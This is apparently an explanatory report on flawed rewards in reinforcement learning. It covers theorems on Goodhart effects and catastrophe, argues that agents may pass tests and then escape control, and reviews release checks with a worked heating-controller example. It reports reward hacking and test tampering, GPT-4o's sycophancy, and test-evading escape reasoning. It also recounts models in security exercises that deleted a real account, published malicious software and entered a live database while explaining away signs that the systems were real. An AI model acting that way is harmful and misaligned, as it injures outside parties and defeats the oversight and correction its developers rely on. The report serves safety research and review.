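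They propose two remedies. The agent could leave unchanged every attribute the reward omits, but it would first have to know what all those attributes are. Or people could regularly update the reward so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the example, people would change the reward at the midpoint. Regular updates guarantee improvement only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with the updates. If the agent might waste resources without limit, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

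### When to stop training

In the table, the true value rises and then falls. This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the pattern in thousands of small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of true and training rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Real designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the pattern occurs in practice.

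They explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the point as far as possible in the direction of the training reward.

In two dimensions, this is like a walker in a fenced field. The true reward increases to the north, but the training reward increases to the north-east. At first, every step north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of due east and follows it to keep increasing the training reward. Every 100 metres along the fence takes the walker about 42 metres further north-east but 34 metres back south. A weaker agent might never reach the fence, and so would not lose this ground.

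Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before this happens. The designer has to state a limit, θ, on the angle between the training reward and the true reward. In the field, the rule is to stop when

progress in the training direction per metre walked < sin θ

The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and sin 45° is about 0.71. The walker makes 1 metre of progress per metre walked before the fence, but only 0.42 along it. Because 0.42 is below 0.71, the rule stops the walker at the fence. But a designer who believes the reward is off by at most 20 degrees will use sin 20°, or 0.34. Because 0.42 is above 0.34, the walker then continues along the fence and loses ground.

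With a correct limit, the rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment. But it also lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the limit could start to fall, even if most of the possible true rewards would still be rising. Designers who knew exactly how wrong their reward was could often correct it instead. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from expert judgements or from the data used to learn the reward, but if the estimate is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

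### When does a flawed reward lead to catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when optimising a flawed reward leads to something much worse than a recommendation service losing some diversity. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. Such a reward lets designers ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it does not rule out any method of finding it. Developers who train a system to imitate people, by contrast, evaluate its actions directly.

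The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. In the first, a humanoid robot acts on the output of an untrained neural network and falls over, which is useless but does little harm. In the second, an extremely capable robot maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It would do everything it could to bring about some arbitrary arrangement of the world, which would probably be terrible for everyone. A safety threshold is set between these baselines, and any result below it is a catastrophe. The threshold can be as high as the first baseline, the status quo, so the term can cover milder results than it ordinarily does, including a system that leaves its designers slightly worse off.

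Their main theorem concerns how much information a safe reward must contain about what the designers want:

information in the reward ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ b)

where D(v ‖ b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

Information is measured in bits. The safety threshold is v, on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1. The baseline b is roughly what the designers can expect from an agent that maximises a reward unrelated to their wishes (the average result plus half its standard deviation). The *attainability*, p, is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, where the average is taken over the environments the agent might face.

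The factor 1/p arises because any good outcome the designers describe may turn out to be impossible, so they also need a second choice, a third and so on. If each outcome is possible in one in a million environments, they need to identify about a million good outcomes before they can expect one to be possible.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline 0.01 and the attainability one in a million. Then

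D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

and the reward must contain at least 2.33 × 1,000,000, or about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs taken on a phone. If the designers get their information by asking people to choose between two recordings, each choice provides at most one bit, so they need at least 2.3 million choices. This would be expensive, but a large company could do it.

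The strong conclusion that no designer could provide enough information therefore requires much more extreme numbers. Lowering the baseline to one in a million only raises D to about 9. Lowering the attainability to one in a trillion raises the bound to 2.3 trillion bits, which would fit on a large hard drive but is far more than people could provide by comparing recordings. Marklund and colleagues reach even larger amounts by supposing that it might take terabytes to describe a single outcome for a coding agent, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for D to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

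The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are not independent, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version in which outcomes belong to groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that this barely reduces the bound, as long as the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible.

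That condition is doubtful for large groups. A power grid can keep running normally in countless ways, and an agent might be able to bring about one of them almost every time. The attainability of that group would then be close to 1, and the bound would be only about 2 bits. The designers would still need a reward that distinguishes a working grid from one whose readings merely look normal, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

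Two further assumptions limit which systems the result covers. The first is that the designers set the objective once and never change it. Cursor, by contrast, changed Composer's reward each time it discovered a hack. The second is that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible reward. Many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximise anything afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

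### Limited optimisation can still help

A third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. The designers start with a set of policies that look equally good before anybody knows the environment, and the agent initially chooses among them at random. It then shifts its choices towards policies with a higher reward. A number called the optimisation pressure, λ (lambda), controls how far it shifts. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to

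e^(λ × reward)

In an invented example with 1,000 policies, 900 do nothing useful and score 0 on both reward and true value. Another 99 help a little and score 1 on both. The last one exploits a flaw in the reward, so its reward is 2 but its true value is −10.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.62 |
| 10 | −9.95 |

A little pressure nearly doubles the average true value, because it favours the 99 helpful policies while the harmful one remains rare. With a lot of pressure, the agent almost always chooses the harmful one.

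The theorem shows that even a reward with very little information about the designers' wishes can improve on the status quo at some level of pressure, as long as some of the starting policies really are better than others. It does not give that level or the size of the improvement. Developers already limit the pressure by stopping training early or penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. These limits also restrict how useful the system can become, so a company competing to release the most capable model has a reason to loosen them.

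### Can designers patch the flaws as they find them?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacks are harmless and that designers can typically rule out any particular failure once they have identified it. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Loopholes in a reward function can matter more as agents improve. Suppose a reward function has 1,000 loopholes, and a weak agent has a 0.01% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the designers patch half of the loopholes, that chance falls to about 4.9%. A stronger agent with a 1% chance of finding each loophole is almost certain to find at least one before the patches, and still has a 99.3% chance after them.

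But some loopholes are more serious than others, and the calculation weights them all equally. Designers can reduce the expected harm much more than these figures suggest by fixing the dangerous ones first or by restricting what the agent can access. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a coding agent for an energy company earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could prevent both changes by giving the agent no access to the limits or the simulator, even if it had not foreseen how the agent would use them.

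Patching works well when somebody notices a failure and the first occurrence does little damage, as with Composer's unnecessary questions. People would also notice a regional blackout, but the first one would do serious damage.

### Can tests identify a dangerous agent?

Testing each new version of an agent is a precaution against sudden changes in behaviour as it becomes more capable, but Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that this will stop working for some agents. They are concerned with *long-term planning agents*, algorithms that choose between plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. The main example is an RL agent that maximises its reward over a long horizon.

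Michael Cohen, the lead author, said on a podcast from the Center for AI Policy that an agent extremely good at maximising reward could get the most reward by taking control of the process that produces it, and then removing anything that might interrupt that process, including people. The argument applies only if the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally when it is uncertain, and considers it possible that controlling its reward signal would bring high reward. The agent must also be able to experiment with that signal without giving up much reward, and a takeover must be possible. Cohen did not claim that every advanced AI system will meet these conditions.

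To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity or make it believe it has one. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent may take it, but a fake one is informative only if the agent doesn't realise it is fake.

Suppose an agent values escape at 100, ordinary use at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it behaves well, it gets 10. If it tries to escape, it gets 100 when the opportunity is real and 0 when it is a test. So it does better to behave whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above 90%. If it is 95% sure during tests that it is being tested, and 95% sure after release that it is not, it will pass every test and then try to escape.

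Cohen expects fake opportunities to catch dangerous agents for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works, but that evidence would not apply to the first agent that recognizes the opportunities as fake. He and his co-authors therefore propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

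One answer is to test what an agent can do instead of what it tends to do. An agent that cannot break out of a secure computer poses no risk of escaping that way, whatever its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish these two kinds of test and expect tendencies to matter more as limits on capability disappear. A test of ability can also mislead if the agent deliberately performs badly.

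Another option is to describe a dangerous situation to a language model and ask what it would do, which gives it no chance to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. In their example, the model is told in a few sentences that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. A working agent would have to notice one email about the replacement among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire-safety policy. It would also have real tools, and could take many steps that no multiple-choice question offers.

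Developers might avoid the dilemma by examining a model's internal workings, which could reveal the plans of an agent that behaves well only during tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judged in March 2026 that such methods were not yet good enough for a rigorous safety assessment.

*Position* (2025) accepts that testing for the most extreme risks is itself dangerous, but proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent can carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these more easily than an agent's goals. But even a short sequence can do serious harm if one of its steps deletes a company's files.

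Developers could also build agents with less incentive to seek control. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens. Its effects outside the room can't increase that reward, but the agent would be too slow and isolated for many commercial uses. He also considers systems that imitate people much safer than systems that maximise reward. He saw the language models of the time as a mixture of the two, with most of their ability coming from imitating human text and the RL part of their training still weak.

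Cohen's argument hardly applies to most RL systems in use, such as the controllers of cooling plants and speed-limit signs. These systems can't tell when they are being tested, so ordinary tests remain informative, within the limits of the simulator and the sensors. The argument matters for language-model agents that can plan over long periods and recognise a test. Cohen and colleagues' proposal applies above some level of capability, which Cohen suggested regulators would have to define through indirect measures. Until somebody defines that level, a developer can't tell from the argument alone whether tests will still work on its next model.

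## What can a safety researcher add that the designers lack?

The advice of 2020 to consult safety researchers came without a full argument. One way to supply it takes five premises:

1. Designers judge a system mainly by the reward it earns.
2. Harmful flaws are often ones that never occurred to the designers.
3. Safety researchers know patterns of failure that recur across systems.
4. Someone who knows these patterns and reads a design from outside will find some of its flaws.
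5. Fixing those flaws early is worth the cost of the consultation.

### Do outsiders find what designers miss?

Designers judge a system by whatever they thought of measuring, which is rarely the reward alone. Of the eight driving papers with shaping rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, most compared policies by some other measure of performance, and only three reported the total reward. A separate measure can show that a high-scoring car drives badly. But the same team chooses both the reward and the measure, and if it forgot passenger comfort when it wrote the reward function, it may well forget it again when deciding what else to measure.

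Designers overlook flaws even in very small tasks. In the food-and-water experiment, Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants wrote a reward function that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote one that worked when the two were in opposite corners. Half of the participants did point out an error at least once before changing their reward function.

Many of these flaws follow patterns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is wrong, as with the boat that circled for points, and designers usually have to rewrite it. In the second, the reward is reasonable but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the task, so designers usually have to repair or restrict the environment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies exploits by their target. For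 example, a language model may learn that its graders like long or flattering answers, find what a grading program fails to check, or rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass.

Someone who knows these cases can ask useful questions about an unfamiliar system. Cursor's coding model learned to make invalid tool calls because the company discarded those examples instead of counting them as failures. Someone who remembers this would ask the designers of any RL system what score the system gets when data are missing.

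Knox and colleagues found many errors in driving rewards they had not designed, which is the best evidence that outsiders find flaws. They still had to write to the designers for details missing from the papers. They were also RL researchers, several of them at Bosch, and not specialists in AI safety. Their success is therefore evidence that a careful reader new to the design can help, whether or not that reader specializes in safety.

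The safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried a similar exercise on a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of RL. They had suggested that an AI system asked to improve someone's fitness could be rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes pointed out that the system could raise the step count by attaching the person's tracker to a paint shaker, and could raise the sleep figure by drugging the person. Silver and Sutton were only sketching an approach, and they had also proposed using people's feedback to correct the reward. The example shows that a practised reader can find possible loopholes quickly, though it doesn't show how many of them a real system would find.

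Reviewing a design in advance also misses problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an RL training run in which the developers audited the environments beforehand, but "the real test came during training". They went on to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. Some fixes were for broken tasks, so not all 305 closed loopholes that the audit had missed.

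Whether a consultation is worth the cost depends on the system. It pays for itself if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the design has a serious flaw its designers would otherwise miss, q is the chance that the consultant finds it in time to prevent the harm, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of the consultation, including delays and false alarms. If p is 10%, q is 30% and C is $15,000, then L has to exceed $500,000. A can-collecting robot is unlikely to do that much damage, but a system that controls the heating in several hundred homes could. A short conversation is easier to justify. If it costs $500 and q is only 10%, L needs to exceed just $50,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured p or q for real consultations.

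### Who is qualified to advise?

A safety researcher can help the developer of a simple controller without knowing how to make powerful RL agents safe. The researcher only has to find a flaw in one reward function, which the developer can then fix. Byrnes calls this kind of trial and error "a great approach for today" but expects it to fail once agents can plan around the people who would switch them off. He writes that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan for making powerful RL agents safe, so a safety researcher's best advice about such an agent may be not to deploy it.

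Another problem is that few safety researchers work on physical control. Byrnes estimates, in a passing remark and not from a survey, that more than 90% of those concerned with human-level AI focus on language models. If that is roughly right, a heating company that approaches one of them at random will probably get someone who has never worked on a controller. Even Byrnes, who studies RL agents, works on hypothetical ones far more capable than a boiler needs. Developers of language-model agents are better placed, since most safety researchers already study systems like theirs.

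Other people may know the hazards of a particular industry better than a safety researcher does. A heating engineer knows when pipes freeze, and a tenant knows which bedroom never gets warm. Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design in practice as joint work between RL practitioners and task experts, who know what they want but usually can't express it as a reward function. A safety researcher can't replace these experts but can ask how a system might do everything they asked for and still cause harm. If the tenant mentions the cold bedroom, the researcher may realise that a controller with a single sensor in the hall isn't rewarded for heating it.

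No single adviser should decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters agreed closely on whether simulated robots had completed their tasks (correlation 0.83), but much less on whether the robots had done so in the way a person would expect (0.54).

The hardest objection to answer is that designers could learn to do the checks themselves. Knox and colleagues published eight checks. Six cover unsafe reward shaping, outcomes ranked in the wrong order, excessive tolerance of risk, loopholes the agent has learned, missing criteria, and overlapping criteria, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill that both include damage to the car. The other two treat trial-and-error tuning and an incomplete description of the task as warning signs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, pairs common failures with the first question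 a designer should ask about each. It also advises designers to record real results separately from the reward.

Tools can make this work easier. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 82% of practitioners preferred choosing rewards with the alignment score, which reduced the mental effort they reported by about a third. Developers can also automate part of the search. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes developers repeatedly using an agent to look for hacks in their training environments and fixing what it found. They kept checking for new shortcuts during training. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of the recorded attempts, though this excludes any the checks missed.

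But many designers have not learned these checks. Knox and colleagues noted that the standard RL textbook, by Sutton and Barto, spends only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no measure of performance already exists. In their white paper on Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues argue that designers of safety-critical systems should hold credentials certified by public authorities, as civil engineers do.

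The checks also become harder as tasks become more complicated. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and it described checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesirable driving as impractical. This is too pessimistic about the simplest checks, since comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes a few minutes. But the concern is reasonable for missing criteria, because designers can't easily list things they haven't thought of. Designers should run the simple checks first and save the outsider's time for what those checks are likely to miss.

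### What a consultation should produce

A consultation should give the designers written results they can act on, since general warnings about RL are of little use to them. The first result should be a list of the assumptions behind the reward. For each assumption, the designers should record how they will check it and what the agent could gain if it were false.

The list helps with the next task, searching for ways the system could score well while doing harm. Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspected loophole by taking a record of the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad part, and comparing the total reward for the two versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour. A consultant can run the same test on imagined behaviour before anyone trains the system.

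This search starts from the reward, so it can miss dangers that arise for other reasons, such as a drone blowing into a tree. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the harm. It treats accidents as failures to keep a whole system under control, even when every part works as intended. Analysts follow five steps:

1. List the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
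2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
3. Identify control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action might come about.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

In the second step, a controller can be a person or an organisation as well as an algorithm, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI. A diagram of a heating system could therefore include the office that handles complaints. In the third step, analysts consider four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller may fail to take it, take it in the wrong situation, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

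A trained neural network has no separate navigation or steering parts for analysts to diagram. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the task into stages. They tried this on a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest, testing how well it avoided obstacles in different winds.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
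| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. A consultation should produce limits of this kind, but the evidence for this one is weak. At 20 flights per condition, a 95% success rate means one flight failed. Even 20 successes out of 20 would not rule out a true failure rate of almost 14%, because a drone that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20 flights (0.86²⁰). On some flights without wind, the drone also came closer to a tree than the required 0.25 metres, a hazard listed in their own analysis.

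The analysis was more useful for finding faults in the training. The drone had not practised in enough wind, and it did not keep strictly to the minimum distance. Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but they did not report whether the changes worked. They also acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard and depends on an accurate simulator.

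The designers should turn what they learn into limits on the system's actions and conditions for stopping it. Both need specific numbers, and a named person needs the authority to switch the system off.

### Recording the results in a Reward Report

A consultation quickly loses its value if nobody records the results and the system then changes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a six-part template for documenting these systems in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*.

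| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, when, and how to contact them |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what they monitor outside the reward, and known reward hacks in the same field |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how those people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How they built and weighted the reward, how they measure each part, and how often they retrain |
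| Evaluation | Which tests they ran and how much those tests reveal about real use |
| System maintenance | When they will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

The log of changes is the main difference from earlier AI documentation, which describes a fixed model or dataset. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also asked designers to record the alternatives they rejected, so that regulators and courts could examine the choice.

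There is more evidence of people teaching and discussing Reward Reports than of developers relying on them. The published examples cover DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender, a traffic simulation and Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Gilbert and colleagues worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on its report, so it is the closest of these to a report by a developer. The report included useful questions, such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, but the paper describes no resulting change to the chatbot.

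*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) invited researchers to a workshop to write more examples. Nathan Lambert also teaches the method in an online course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that many influential RL systems belong to private companies that face little regulation, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". Volunteers can write reports from published information, but they can't examine a reward function that a company keeps secret.

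### A heating controller in occupied homes

Suppose a landlord installs a learning controller in 500 rented flats. It sets the temperature in each flat and keeps learning throughout the winter. The landlord pays for the heat and wants low bills and contented tenants, so the daily reward for each flat is

reward = −(kilowatt-hours of heat) − 50 × (number of complaints)

Keeping a flat at 20°C takes 40 kilowatt-hours a day, and keeping it at 16°C takes 28. The lower setting therefore saves 12 kilowatt-hours a day, worth 12 points, while a complaint deducts 50 points. If tenants complain at most once a day, the lower setting scores higher whenever the daily chance of a complaint is below 12/50, or 24%.

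The designers test the controller on simulated tenants who complain on 30% of cold days and never on warm ones. Keeping a flat cold then loses 15 points a day in complaints and saves only 12, so the controller learns to keep it warm. But real tenants may stop complaining if nothing happens when they do. Suppose the chance of a complaint falls to 5% after ten cold days. Compared with a warm flat, a cold one then earns

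first ten days: 10 × (12 − 15) = −30 in total
each later day: 12 − 2.5 = +9.5

The controller has made up the loss by the fourteenth day. Over a 180-day winter, it gains 1,585 points by keeping the flat cold. The designers would see complaints fall after an early peak and might conclude that tenants were happy with the new system.

Some tenants never complain, perhaps because they fear the landlord or don't know whom to call. The controller can learn to keep their flats cold without waiting for them to give up. A penalty of 500 would lower the threshold from 24% to 2.4% but would not protect these tenants.

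Exploration can do harm even if the final policy is good. If the controller tries the cold setting in a random 1% of flats each day, five flats will be cold each day, which adds up to 900 flat-days of cold over the winter. Some of these will affect newborn babies or people who are ill. The controller may also learn to switch off the heating in empty flats, because nobody is there to complain, and the pipes could freeze.

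Tenants may also change their behaviour in response to the controller. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues note that people may adapt their clothing and habits to a smart thermostat, and that their other appliances may use more electricity. Here, tenants might buy electric heaters and so pay for part of their own heating. The landlord's meter would then record less heat, which would raise the controller's reward. If a heater stood near the thermostat, the controller might also turn down the heating in every other room.

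A heating engineer would probably think of the frozen pipes, and a tenants' group would know that people give up complaining. A safety researcher would ask what besides a comfortable flat could reduce complaints. The designers could ask that too, but they chose complaints as their measure of comfort, so they may be less likely to question that measure.

Going through the four kinds of unsafe action would give the designers a first set of limits.

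| Unsafe action | Example | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to heat | The pipes freeze in an empty flat | Keep every flat above 8°C |
| Reducing heat in the wrong situation | The controller experiments on a flat with a newborn baby | Experiment only with consent, and only between 19°C and 22°C |
| Heating too late | The flat is still cold when the tenants get up | Start an hour before the time they choose |
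| Keeping the heat low for too long | One cold night becomes a cold week | End every experiment after three hours |

The landlord could also fit a separate, ordinary thermostat that keeps occupied flats at 18°C or above. This would prevent the coldest conditions but would not remove the incentive to underheat. If a day at 18°C takes 34 kilowatt-hours, the controller still gains 6 points a day by keeping a quiet tenant's flat at 18°C instead of 20°C.

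The reward therefore has to change as well. The designers could let tenants choose a temperature and penalise the controller for falling short of it:

reward = −(kilowatt-hours of heat) − 0.25 × (degrees below the chosen temperature × hours)

If a tenant chooses 20°C, the controller now loses 0.25 × 2 × 24 = 12 points for a day at 18°C and gains only 6, whether or not the tenant complains. The designers would still monitor complaints, but the controller could no longer gain reward by reducing them.

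They would also need conditions for stopping. Any tenant should be able to switch back to the ordinary thermostat, and the system should do so automatically if a sensor fails or a flat stays below 17°C for two hours. If inspections find tenants using their own heaters in more than 2% of flats, the landlord should pause learning everywhere and find out why.

The new reward creates another loophole if the only sensor is in the hall and the controller can adjust each radiator separately. The controller would then earn the most reward by heating the hall and leaving the bedrooms cold. The designers could put a sensor in every bedroom, but this would cost more, and some tenants might not want one there.

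## Have reviews before release caught these failures?

AI companies review their models before release, but they mostly test the finished model instead of examining its reward function while the design can still change. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how such reviews have worked for language models trained with RL. Two involved *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

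| Model | Who examined it | Warning before release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025) | OpenAI's staff and a small group of users | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | Release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | Anthropic's staff and outside testers | Slightly worse results on alignment tests | Release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI's staff | Poor results on alignment tests | No release |

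### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

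OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering reply 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

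honest reply: 1 + 0.5w
flattering reply: 0.8 + 0.9w

The flattering reply scores higher once w is above 0.5. If two changes each add 0.3 to w, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. OpenAI had tested many of its changes individually, and each had looked beneficial.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the review could still have caught the problem. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. It had no test for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from some of the staff who talk to each model before launch, who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

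The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. The testers' impressions didn't depend on these ratings, but they were vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

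OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Outside the company, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown the year before that training on users' ratings can teach a chatbot to encourage harmful choices. A safety researcher who saw the plan for the new reward could have pointed to that experiment and asked for a similar test. But the advice would have helped only if somebody had been required to act on it, and OpenAI had no such requirement even for advice from its own researchers.

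OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence rests on judgement and user trials go well. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try new models early and give direct feedback.

Real use exposed the problem much faster than the review had. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That speed depended on the fault being easy to see. Finding it through real use also meant that the public, not a group of volunteers, had tested the update.

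### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's four incidents happened during pre-release testing. The company regularly gives its models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. An outside partner had built the exercises involved in the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) named Irregular as the partner in the first three incidents, and Anthropic later said that the same partner had built the exercises in all four. The exercises were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment connected them to the internet.

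Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise but could not because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. The model then took over another organisation's machine and read somebody's personal information.

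Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. To test this, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

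Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. No one noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of the records afterwards.

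Random sampling can easily miss rare events. In its first search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents across six runs of the exercises. A random 1% sample of those records would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six. Anthropic began the search only because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The search also missed a group of records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting material for outside investigators. A wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Axios reported that the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

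Anthropic had one faint warning about Mythos 5 before release. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second version's training omitted these tasks and penalized unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

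The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake, and a later experiment supports this view. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, while a version trained on a larger set of such tasks averaged 2.8. As with GPT-4o, the developer chose the model that people preferred using despite a weak sign of trouble. However, both original versions misbehaved in similar ways, so choosing the other one might not have prevented the break-in.

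Anthropic found no single root cause, so it is not proven that a misspecified reward caused the incidents. There is some evidence that rewards can produce such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. That version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's released models attacked it. But if the reward had directly taught Mythos 5 its biased reasoning, that reasoning should have become more common during training. Anthropic measured milder forms of it, which fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end.

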